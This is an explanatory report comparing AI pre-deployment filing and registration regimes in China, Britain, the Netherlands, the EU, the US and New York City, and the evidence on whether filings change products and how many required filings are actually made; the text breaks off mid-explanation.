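# Do Mandatory Pre-Deployment Filings Change What AI Developers Build?

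## What is a pre-deployment filing, and how could one change a product?

A pre-deployment filing is a set of information about an AI system that an organisation must give to a public authority, or publish, before the system goes into use or soon afterwards. It usually covers who built the system, what it is for, and how it was tested or safeguarded. A filing regime is the rule that creates this duty. A register is the database or list that holds the filings, and it may be open to everyone or mainly to officials. The duty can fall on the provider, which develops the system or offers it under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, such as an employer or a government department.

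In November 2021, Britain began piloting a public register of the algorithms its government uses. China began requiring companies in March 2022 to file the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or goods people see, and by mid-2023 it had extended the requirement to generative AI. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to publish a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety documents when they release one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a registration requirement for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring software among its examples of such systems.

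These regimes have different aims. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that they have little in common beyond the name. British guidance refers to public trust and accountability. In China, a filing is a condition of entering the market, and some local governments also use it to attract AI firms. Pi and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether either register works, arguing that people must first agree on what a register is for.

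### From notification to licence

One way to sort filing regimes is by what happens if the authority never answers. Under notification after launch, the product is already in use when officials hear of it. Under filing before launch, the provider must submit first but may then deploy without waiting for a reply. Under filing with review, officials can examine the filing or the system and delay or stop deployment, but a provider that hears no objection may proceed. Under licensing, the product stays off the market until officials approve it. A regime's legal name is a poor guide to which type it is in practice.

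Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools. The government made the standard "mandatory" for central departments in February 2024, but Pi and colleagues found no statute behind it, no outside check on the records and no penalty for a missing one. The standard is a weakly enforced form of notification, and a department can deploy a tool without registering it.

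The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is an example of filing before launch. Despite the database's name, the European Commission's *Article 49*, the current text of the registration duty, also requires a provider to register a system that it has concluded is *not* high-risk under one of the Act's exceptions. An entry does not amount to official approval. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, which governs the database, providers enter their own data, and the process does not include a review by an official. Any checking happens elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a registering provider submits a copy of its declaration of conformity, which is its own statement that the system meets the rules. Only biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside inspection body.

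China's word for filing, *bei'an*, means roughly putting something on record. The 2022 rules let a recommendation service file within ten working days *after* launch, and the 2023 rules for generative AI refer back to the same procedure. On paper, this is notification, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a stricter second procedure for public generative AI services, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had set up this procedure, in which officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. Angela Huyue Zhang had written that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan had written that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied, much as a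 licensing body would. The interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, but Zhang's fits the lighter procedures that run alongside, such as the original algorithm filing, which the lawyers described as largely a formality.

The American scheme differs most from its official description. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system whose governing framework the administration has not published. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, instead faulted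 the order for not making its scheme mandatory, but wrote a week before the withdrawal. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, perhaps comes closest to reconciling these readings by arguing that the order rests on broad executive discretion. Such a scheme stops being voluntary when officials use another power, such as export controls.

### How a filing could reach the product

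Suppose a company has a chatbot ready and a filing rule applies to it. Why would the chatbot come out any different?

The most direct way a filing can change a product is for officials to review it and demand changes. To do this, they need the power to hold the product back and the skill to find problems with it. Chinese officials have the power, but Pi and colleagues doubt whether they can fully verify the technical material that companies send them. The effect also depends on what officials look for. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control comes first in the Chinese tests, so a model may change a lot during review without becoming safer in any sense a foreign reader would have in mind.

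A filing might also change a product before anyone reads it. To fill in a form about risks, somebody in the company has to find out what the risks are, and may discover a fault that the engineers would rather fix than write down. Pi and colleagues similarly argue that preparing, reviewing and maintaining records reshapes how an organisation works. The effect seems to depend heavily on the form. China has separate self-assessment templates for seven categories of algorithm, so the maker of a recommendation system must address manipulation and user autonomy, while the maker of a chatbot must address misinformation and harmful outputs. Britain uses one template for everything. Timing also matters, because a compliance officer who fills in the form a week before launch, when the product is finished, is unlikely to change much.

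Publishing filings could also change a product, because a company that knows journalists, rivals and claimants' lawyers will read its filing may drop a feature it would not want to defend. This depends on people reading the entries and on the entries containing enough detail to be useful. Britain has had some readers and some useful entries. Amnesty International, for example, used register entries in a 2025 investigation of police algorithms. The CAC, by contrast, releases its algorithm filings as batches of Word documents with a few lines on each algorithm, and offers no way to search them. Critics of registers warn of "transparency theater", in which a vague public entry reassures people without telling them anything. If they are right, publication could even reduce the pressure on the filer.

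A filing also records who knew what and when. If a system later does harm, a company that listed the danger in its filing can hardly plead ignorance, and one that left it out may have to explain the omission. Some regimes also tie the record to a named person. China requires the identity papers and proof of employment of an "algorithm responsible person", Britain makes a senior official answerable for each record, and the EU database will hold the names of the people responsible for registering a system. Naming people is meant to make them more careful beforehand, but it also gives them an equally good reason to write as little as possible.

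All of these would change a product for roughly the reason the rule's drafters intended. But a firm can also redesign, relabel or withhold a system just to avoid being covered by the rule. Bit Wise suggests that Chinese firms may shift from consumers to business customers, for whom the hurdles are lower, or launch abroad while they wait for a decision at home, but it gives no examples of either.

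Under the EU's AI Act, software in a water or power network is high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, that depends on the purpose the provider has set for the software, and software intended only to optimise performance does not count. A provider may therefore be tempted to describe a borderline product as an efficiency tool. The duty to register systems that providers have exempted as not high-risk seems meant to discourage this sort of self-classification, but it applies only to providers who invoke the exception, and the same amendment shortened what they must enter.

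The amendment also exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. The exemption gives developers of other systems a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would fix known faults.

When a company keeps a system off the market, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the rule stopped something dangerous or the company just did not want to do the paperwork.

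### What would count as evidence

Comparing products before and after a rule takes effect is a weak test of the rule's impact on AI, because the products change so fast anyway. Firms may also adjust early, once they see the rule coming, so products from the "before" period may already reflect it. And filing duties seldom come without other requirements. China's 2023 rules for generative AI introduced both a duty to file and a duty to keep outputs in line with "core socialist values". If Chinese chatbots grew more cautious after the summer of 2023, the content rule alone might have caused the change.

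It is better to bring in similar systems that the rule does not cover, and to compare the two changes:

effect of the rule = (covered systems after − covered systems before) − (other systems after − other systems before)

Suppose a city introduces a filing rule for hiring tools, and researchers track the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The average ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85 in the city and from 0.75 to 0.82 in places without the rule. If researchers compared only the city's figures before and after, they would attribute the full gain of 0.10 to the rule, but it seems that 0.07 would have happened anyway, leaving an effect of 0.03. That estimate is correct only if the city and the other places would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and they may not have. A provider that sells one product everywhere will carry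 its improvements to places without the rule, which hides part of the effect. Firms that fear the rule may also move out of its reach, adding the systems that least resemble the rest to the comparison group.

Records of review are more direct evidence of how a filing changes a product. A file containing the version a company submitted, the objection officials raised and the version that went on sale would show what changed and at whose request. It would not show what the company fixed before submitting, and it could not rule out that the company would have made the change anyway. Such files are rarely public, and Pi and colleagues could not observe how Chinese officials check what they receive. In Bit Wise, lawyers who guided companies through review describe them retuning a model, sometimes more than once, until the CAC is satisfied. Their account is evidence that review changes some models,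 but it does not establish how many or by how much.

Governments mostly publish counts of filings, which don't show whether filing changed a product. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of completed filings, gives a total of 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, up from 190 models in August 2024. The rise might reflect strict enforcement, lax review or just many new chatbots. The notice covers only completed filings, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up or were sent back. A further 955 entries are for applications that only call a model someone else has already filed.

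Filing counts are also hard to interpret. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has two algorithm filings for one model, ERNIE, because it sells the model to both consumers and businesses. DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had two entries by that November, while the internet company Tencent had 33. Shenzhen also pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, a subsidy large enough to produce filings whether or not it improves anything.

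British numbers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The register grew from fewer than ten tools in 2022 to roughly eighty by 2025. Most of that growth came after the duty began, which is decent evidence that the duty produced records. One record, for a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, said that an impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the tool could harm, would come before deployment. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared and the police had put the tool on hold, which Pi and colleagues could learn only from other sources. The count still includes the tool. The problem is clearer in the trial version of the EU database, where the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* lists 23 entries, including one from a provider named "High Risk Test CY" that is apparently a test.

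### The main AI regimes

No real European list exists yet because the European Parliament and Council postponed the sections of the AI Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. The registration article is in a later section that they did not postpone, but no system falls under it without the definition. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed sensitive uses, which are the ones that must register.

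Europe's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, are further along. Since August 2025, providers have had to notify the Commission when a model passes a set threshold of computing power, among other duties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

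| Regime | Who files | When | Who reviews | What is public | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm filing | Providers of public-facing services | Within ten working days of launch on paper; some app stores want the number first | CAC, largely as a formality | Name, category, purpose and filing number | In force since March 2022 |
| China: generative AI filing | Providers of public generative AI services | Before launch, in practice | CAC and its local offices, with tests of the model | Successful filings only | In force since 2023 |
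| Britain: transparency standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | No fixed deadline | Nobody outside the filing body | Most of the record | Mandatory since February 2024, without penalties |
| EU: high-risk database | Providers, and public authorities as deployers | Before sale or use | No official check of entries | Most entries; not those on policing and migration | Not yet in application; due 2 December 2027 |
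| EU: general-purpose models | Providers of the largest models | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold | European Commission | Summary of training content | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US: federal framework | Developers of the most advanced models | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Framework unpublished | Operating; voluntary in name |
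| California: frontier model law | Developers of frontier models | At or before release | No review before release | Safety framework and a report on each model | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Audit no more than a year before use | Independent auditor | Summary of the audit | Enforced since July 2023 |

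## What do filings record, and does anyone check them?

A filing's potential effect depends on what the filer must disclose and who reads it. China collects a lot of information through its algorithm filings but publishes very little of it. Britain and the Netherlands designed their forms for the public to read. The EU's database for high-risk AI systems will also be public, except for a closed section on policing and migration. Only the Chinese authority examines entries before deployment, and for ordinary algorithms it mostly examines the paperwork.

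| Register | What the authority receives | What the public sees | Reporting changes | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm filing | Company papers, product details, technical fields and a security self-assessment | Name, category, company, application, purpose and filing number | Within 10 working days; within 20 of ending a service | Procedural check online |
| Britain: transparency standard | The same record that the public sees | Both tiers of the record, minus sensitive details | After "substantive" changes, no deadline | None from outside the filing body |
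| Netherlands: algorithm register | The same entry that the public sees | Purpose, responsible use and functioning, largely in free text | No binding duty | None required |
| EU: high-risk database | Up to 13 items from providers, 5 from public authorities | The same items, except for policing and migration | Continuous duty, no deadline in days | No official check of entries |

### What Chinese companies send in

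Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese form comes from a user manual that the CAC posted in February 2022. The Pekingnology newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through it screen by screen. A company enters its business details and number of monthly users. It describes each function of the product in under 500 characters and the algorithm in up to 200, and answers a yes-or-no question about whether the inputs include biometric or identity data. It also uploads a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, in a file of up to 20 megabytes, and a second file with the text it proposes to make public.

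Readers of the manual disagree about whether companies must identify their training data. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, say companies must name every dataset used to train the model, whether open-source or in-house, and give its source. Pekingnology read that part of the form as optional. If that is right, the most revealing technical field on the form may often be blank. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the filing gives officials the code itself, contrary to what some commentators had assumed.

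The self-assessment should contain the detail. Pi and colleagues compared the CAC's seven templates and found that all of them require measures to reduce risk and protect users' rights, but their other requirements vary. Makers of recommendation, search and ranking algorithms must have safeguards for the diversity of content. Only makers of scheduling algorithms, such as those that assign orders to delivery riders, must evaluate the algorithm's decisions. Only the two generative AI templates have a section on data security, so the maker of a video app's recommender can complete a "security" self-assessment that has no such section. For the stricter generative AI filing, companies also submit a service agreement, their rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and officials test the model.

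The public sees none of this, so the self-assessment can change a product only through the officials who receive it or through the work of writing it. The officials may not always have understood the algorithms well enough to assess them. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, resorted to "metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to the CAC. But Sheehan and Du also expected the register to help officials see what they did not yet know and ask for more information. The longer list of documents for generative AI suggests that this prediction was right.

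### One real entry

The Chinese register's first public batch, released in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms in about a page each. Sheehan and Du thought the entries were almost empty. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a calculation anyone could have guessed, in which the algorithm adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

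The entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, is a fairer test because it gives more detail. The table compares the text Pekingnology translated with what the CAC's form collects.

| What an outsider might ask | Douyin's published text | What the CAC's form collects |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | Device, location and behaviour, including searches and purchases | Also whether inputs include biometric or identity data |
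| What does it predict? | The chance that a user will interact with an item | A short description of the algorithm |
| Does it show people things outside their habits? | Yes: some rarely watched categories, in an unstated share, and one random item each time | Not known |
| Can staff push items up or down? | "Intervention" appears among the mechanisms, without explanation | Possibly covered under "algorithm strategy" |
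| Which datasets trained it? | Samples of user behaviour, with no further detail | Names and sources of datasets, perhaps optional |
| What risks did the company find? | Only the "information cocoon", in which people see more and more of the same | The security self-assessment |
| How many people use it? | Not given | Monthly active users |
| What protects children? | Not given | Youth protection measures |

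An outsider can learn from the filing roughly how Douyin's recommender worked in 2022, though most of the description would fit any large video app. The exception is the random item, a specific claim about the design that a researcher with a few test accounts could check, at least roughly. An outsider can't learn from the filing whether the app harms anyone or whether the description is still accurate.

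The 2022 rules encourage companies to use tactics such as "scattering interventions", meaning measures that break up runs of similar content, and Douyin's entry lists "scattering" and "intervention" among its mechanisms. The company may have added these features because of the rule, or it may already have had them and used the official words to describe them. Readers can't tell which from the entry, so they can't tell whether filing changed the product.

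So registers provide only weak transparency here. The public learns that the algorithm exists, who runs it and what the company is willing to say about it.

### What the lists show in bulk

A few lines about one algorithm are more useful when they can be read alongside thousands of similar entries. Pi and colleagues compiled the CAC's files and counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities by November 2025, with 76% of the entities filing only once. Generative AI services for end users made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative tools for business clients another 20%. The register began with recommendation algorithms, but within about two years it consisted mostly of generative AI.

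In April 2025, *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a report by the consultancy Trivium China, combined the algorithm lists with the separate list of generative AI filings. It found 3,739 generative tools, with 250 to 300 more added each month. Five provinces and cities accounted for nearly 80% of the tools. Organisations with ties to the state had registered about 22%, and foreign companies 0.5%. The most common specialised uses were education, with 222 tools, and health, with 203, while farming had 11.

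Some of these findings depend as much on information Trivium China added as on the register itself. The CAC does not record a company's state ties or a tool's industry, so Trivium identified state ties from state databases and had DeepSeek's model assign industries, with a human check of 500 entries. Researchers can still learn a lot from the register, even though officials did not design it for them, and no comparable list exists for private companies in Europe or the United States.

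The totals have grown since. The generative AI list went from 505 entries in April 2025, by Trivium China's count, to 1,245 at the end of October 2026, according to the CAC. For the much longer algorithm list, the November 2025 count is the most reliable figure. If entries kept arriving at the rate of early 2025, the list would now have passed 9,000, but that is an extrapolation.

Pi and colleagues take the share of single filers to mean that most participants are small. However, they counted legal entities, and large groups file through subsidiaries. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, is missing from their top five, which Tencent leads, but Trivium China grouped subsidiaries under their parents and put Alibaba first with 66. Some single filers must therefore belong to large groups. These are probably a minority, since Trivium China estimated that 2,353 company names represented around 2,000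 separate businesses.

Counting entries also reveals little about which ones matter. DeepSeek first appeared in the batch of June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. Its name, category and line about purpose would not have set it apart. By April 2025, 971 entries had "large model" in their descriptions, and Trivium China suspected that most were lightly adjusted copies of a few well-known models. An official with the full files might have been better able to identify the important entries, if the training data fields were complete.

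### Britain and the Netherlands

A British record has two tiers, and departments must complete both. Tier 1 is a short plain-language summary with a contact address. Tier 2 is much longer and covers the supplier, how the department bought the tool and which alternatives it considered, how staff did the job before, who reviews the output and how a citizen can appeal. It also has fields for the model's performance and the data behind it, including any gaps and sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Risks, mitigations and impact assessments come at the end.

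During the pilot, the public could see only Tier 1 and had to ask for the rest. Departments now publish both tiers by default, although they may withhold details on grounds similar to the exemptions in freedom of information law. The police record for grading the risk of domestic abuse, which later went out of date, shows the difference from China. It lists 46 separate risk factors that a reader could dispute, while Weibo's coefficient gives a reader almost nothing to dispute.

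Britain is weaker at keeping records accurate. Pi and colleagues note that a department should update its record when a pilot goes into full use, when new training data comes in or when the surrounding process changes. But the department decides which changes are substantive, and it has no deadline for updating the record. A House of Lords committee argued in 2022 that a register would stay reliable only with regular reviews of the entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones. The government made the standard mandatory two years later without adopting either measure.

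The Dutch form is less detailed. The national register opened in December 2022, and participation is voluntary, so an agency that lets an entry go out of date breaks no registration duty. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that the register's publication standard has four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. In the functioning section, agencies must state whether the system is self-learning. The standard has no separate field for training data, only a free-text "data" box that covers both what the system learned from and what it processes in daily use. A rival standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, separates the two and adds an optional question about bias.

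A better form would not have solved everything, because agencies had room to describe their risks and mostly didn't. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, in which only 5% of Dutch entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The oversight bodies and campaign groups that were supposed to use the register told her that its information was of limited use to them. Neither the Dutch nor the Eurocities form has a place to attach a model card, the short technical sheet on performance and limits that many developers already write. Adding one would take little effort and would give expert readers technical information they could use.

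### The European database

The EU database's fields are listed in Annex VIII of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full. The provider of a high-risk system fills in up to 13 items, most of which identify the company and the product. The informative ones are the intended purpose, a "basic and concise description" of the system's data and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. No field is reserved for training data, test results or known risks. The instructions may be the most informative item, because providers write them for customers who have to operate the system.

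Public authorities that use a high-risk system add their own entry, with summaries of their impact assessments on fundamental rights and data protection. Private deployers do not have to, so a rejected job applicant could look up a hiring tool in the database but could not find out there whether a particular company uses it.

Under the Act, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can get much more information than the database contains. They can demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data, and they can see the source code if they give reasons. For them, the database is an index of which systems exist and whom to ask, so its accuracy is important. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the annex doesn't specify how many days they have to do so.

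The European Commission had proposed to abolish registration for systems that the provider has judged not to be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the amendment, kept registration but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to list the member states where they offer the system or summarize why it is not high-risk, but they must still name the legal condition they rely on. According to the preamble, the shorter entry is more proportionate, and authorities can ask for the provider's full assessment. Journalists and competitors cannot, so they will see which exemption a company has claimed but not why it applies. Since companies have good reason to stretch these exemptions, the deleted summary was probably the most useful item in the entry.

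Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, and it holds less information than the public section. Providers fill in only seven of the 13 items required in the public section, including the system's name, purpose and countries of use. They leave out the description of how the system works, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. Public authorities leave out both impact assessment summaries. If a provider has judged a police tool not to be high-risk, the entry also omits the exemption the provider relied on.

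There is a reasonable case for keeping some police methods from the public, because suspects could use the information to avoid detection. That does not explain why the officials' own copy contains so little. Perhaps the drafters feared leaks, or assumed that an authority would ask for the papers whenever it had doubts, though an authority that sees only seven identifying facts has little basis for doubt.

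None of this has been put into practice yet. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission will not open the real database until the second half of 2027. Henning also said that companies may have had to register from 2 August 2026 regardless, but it is hard to see what they would have had to register, or where, because the definition of a high-risk system was postponed too.

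### An audit of two German platforms

Germany has no national register of AI systems, but it has two large public catalogues, which Peljto and colleagues audited from the outside. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI) covers public administration. It started in January 2025 with 46 working applications and had 115 by May 2026, plus 205 that were planned or being phased out. The Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform", or PLS) lists 1,305 projects, largely from research and industry. Both catalogues are voluntary, so the audit shows what organisations disclose when they don't have to.

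The auditors based their checklists on the requirements in Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a German register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They marked each item "Yes", "No", "Partially" or "No Access", using only what an ordinary visitor can see. "No Access" means that an outsider cannot tell whether the requirement is met, and it does not count as a failure.

The platforms did fairly well on basic information. Of 33 items on what a register should say about each system, MaKI met 25 and PLS met 23. The failures are concentrated in the information on risk. PLS missed all nine risk items, from the risk class to the impact assessments. MaKI gives a risk class but does not explain how it was determined.

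Even these scores are somewhat generous. MaKI earned a "Yes" for having a field on data protection impact assessments, although the field was blank in every entry that Peljto and colleagues analysed. The paper is inconsistent on fundamental rights assessments, with a "Yes" in the checklist but "partially fulfilled" in the explanation. Every item also has the same weight, so a missing logo lowers a platform's score as much as a missing rights assessment. The auditors acknowledge this weakness.

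A register can also meet a respectable published standard without disclosing details of training data and validation, which an expert would look for first. Lorenz's proposal, much like the Dutch one, has a single field for the information a system uses and how it operates, and both platforms passed it. Yet the auditors report that details of training data and validation are generally not public on either.

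Of the audit's ten items on the collection and review of submitted data, eight were marked "No Access" for MaKI and five for PLS. PLS staff look at new entries, but their criteria are not visible, and the online form accepts any text in its fields. MaKI's "AI method" field mixes techniques with whole disciplines and areas of use, which suggests that nobody checks the entries closely. Peljto and colleagues recommend that both platforms publish their deadlines, their review steps and the names of those responsible, which they could do without opening their internal systems to the public.

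## How many of the systems that should be filed are filed?

Coverage is the number of systems that organisations have filed divided by the number that the law requires them to file. Researchers can usually count the filings, but they rarely know how many were required. An organisation with no entry may not use any such system, or it may have read the rule and concluded, perhaps correctly, that the rule did not apply.

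New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied case. Two groups of researchers have searched for the filings, and state auditors have since examined how the city enforces the law.

### An employer decides whether its own tool counts

Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that score, rank or sort people for a job or a promotion. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The audit must be less than a year old. Employers do not send anything to the city, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, keeps no public collection of audits, so anyone who wants to count them has to visit employers' websites one at a time.

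The main number in an audit is the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. As a rule of thumb, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage.

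Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the publication duty, and one that fails to publish has broken it even if its ratio is 0.95.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and give its score the same 40% weight, but only one would be covered. If the first gives the interview 35% and experience 25%, the score is the heaviest factor and the law applies. If the second gives the interview 45% and experience 15%, the law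 does not apply as long as the score is never used to overrule another conclusion. Applicants and researchers cannot see these weights, and an employer that does not want to be covered can change them.

In practice, the duty also falls on the wrong party. Most employers lease these tools from software companies, which hold the models and much of the data. The law binds only the employers, because a city can regulate those within its borders but has little power over a software company in another state.

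### Two searches for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the filings in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. Each student searched an employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a keen applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice telling candidates about a tool, and 11 had posted both.

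The sample came mostly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Wright and colleagues included some employers because an earlier search had found their audits, which would, if anything, raise the count of audits. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, which would lower the count of notices.

Finding 18 filings among 391 employers implies a compliance rate of 5% only if all 391 used tools that the law covers. If 100 did, the rate was 18%, and if only 20 did, it was 90%. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no filing and cannot tell whether there should have been one. They list seven possible reasons for a missing filing, only some of which are breaches of the law. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have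 decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but be withholding it as a legal precaution, may have posted it somewhere hard to find, or may have notified candidates by email or post.

Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The remaining company said that, to comply, it had chosen not to use automated hiring tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. So the law changed what at least one employer did, although that employer seems to have kept the tools and only stopped using them in one city.

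Employers also seemed unsure which tools the law covered. One posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer above it that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt a tool from the law.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours going through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites in the 18 months after enforcement began in July 2023. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or positions. Thirty-one organisations, including some software vendors, had posted them. The employers among them made up about 2% of the Fortune 500.

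According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between 2% and 98% overstates noncompliance if much of that software only stores applications and schedules interviews, or if some of the companies hire few people in New York. Nobody has a good estimate of how many use a tool that meets the city's definition. Still, companies with the most applicants are the most likely to need automated screening, and it would be surprising if only one in fifty of them used it in a way the law covers. Coverage is probably low, but neither search can show how low.

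Yearly renewals are a slightly firmer test of compliance, because an employer that has published one audit has more or less admitted that the law may apply to it. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool or posted the new audit on another page. Still, a renewal rate of about half among known filers suggests that employers easily stop filing when nobody keeps a list. Employers also tended to post the new audit at the old one's web address, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

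Even a posted audit may contain little data from the employer that posted it. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appear to share some underlying results. When there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will tend to make a tool appear to treat everyone alike, whatever the tool does, but an employer that posted such an audit would still count as a filer.

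### Do the unflattering audits get published?

An employer with a poor result has a strong reason not to publish it. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. But publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which may cost the employer far more. Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is safer.

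To illustrate with invented numbers how this could affect the public record, suppose employers in a city use 100 tools, of which 60 would look fair in an audit and 40 would not. Employers publish 20% of the fair-looking results and 2% of the others.

| | Looks fair | Looks unfair | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in use | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Share published | 20% | 2% | 12.8% |
| Expected published audits | 12 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

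The share of published audits that look fair is then 12 ÷ 12.8, or about 94%, although only 60% of the tools are fair. If employers published both kinds at the same rate, the figure would be 60% even if few of them published. Low coverage leaves few audits to examine, but it makes the record misleading only when the decision to publish depends on the result.

New York's record appears similar to the invented one. In the 13 distinct reports that the Cornell study analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not quite match. Some of the auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit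 with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer did not answer when asked why.

In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, while nine in 386 is a share of individual ratios, so both figures can be right. The Cornell reports had about 30 ratios each, because auditors calculate one for every sex, every racial group and every combination of the two. If 2.3% of ratios (nine in 386) fell below 0.8 at random, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one that low. This is only a rough check, because low ratios surely cluster in practice.

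If a tool "fails" when any single group falls below four-fifths, about half of the published audits fail. The auditors' remark that perhaps most tools fall short therefore describes the published record fairly well. This also weakens the case for heavy selective publication, since employers are plainly not suppressing every bad number. The better evidence for selective publication comes from interviews in which auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then withheld the result, but there is no count of these clients. Some selection almost certainly happens, but we can't reliably estimate how much from the audits that employers chose to post.

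Missing data undermines the audits that do exist. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, so the auditor must leave them out of the ratios and report how many there were. Of the audits, 83% had such gaps, and in several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the true selection rate for women must lie somewhere between two extremes. At the low end, all *x* were women and the tool rejected them all. At the high end, all were women and it advanced them all:

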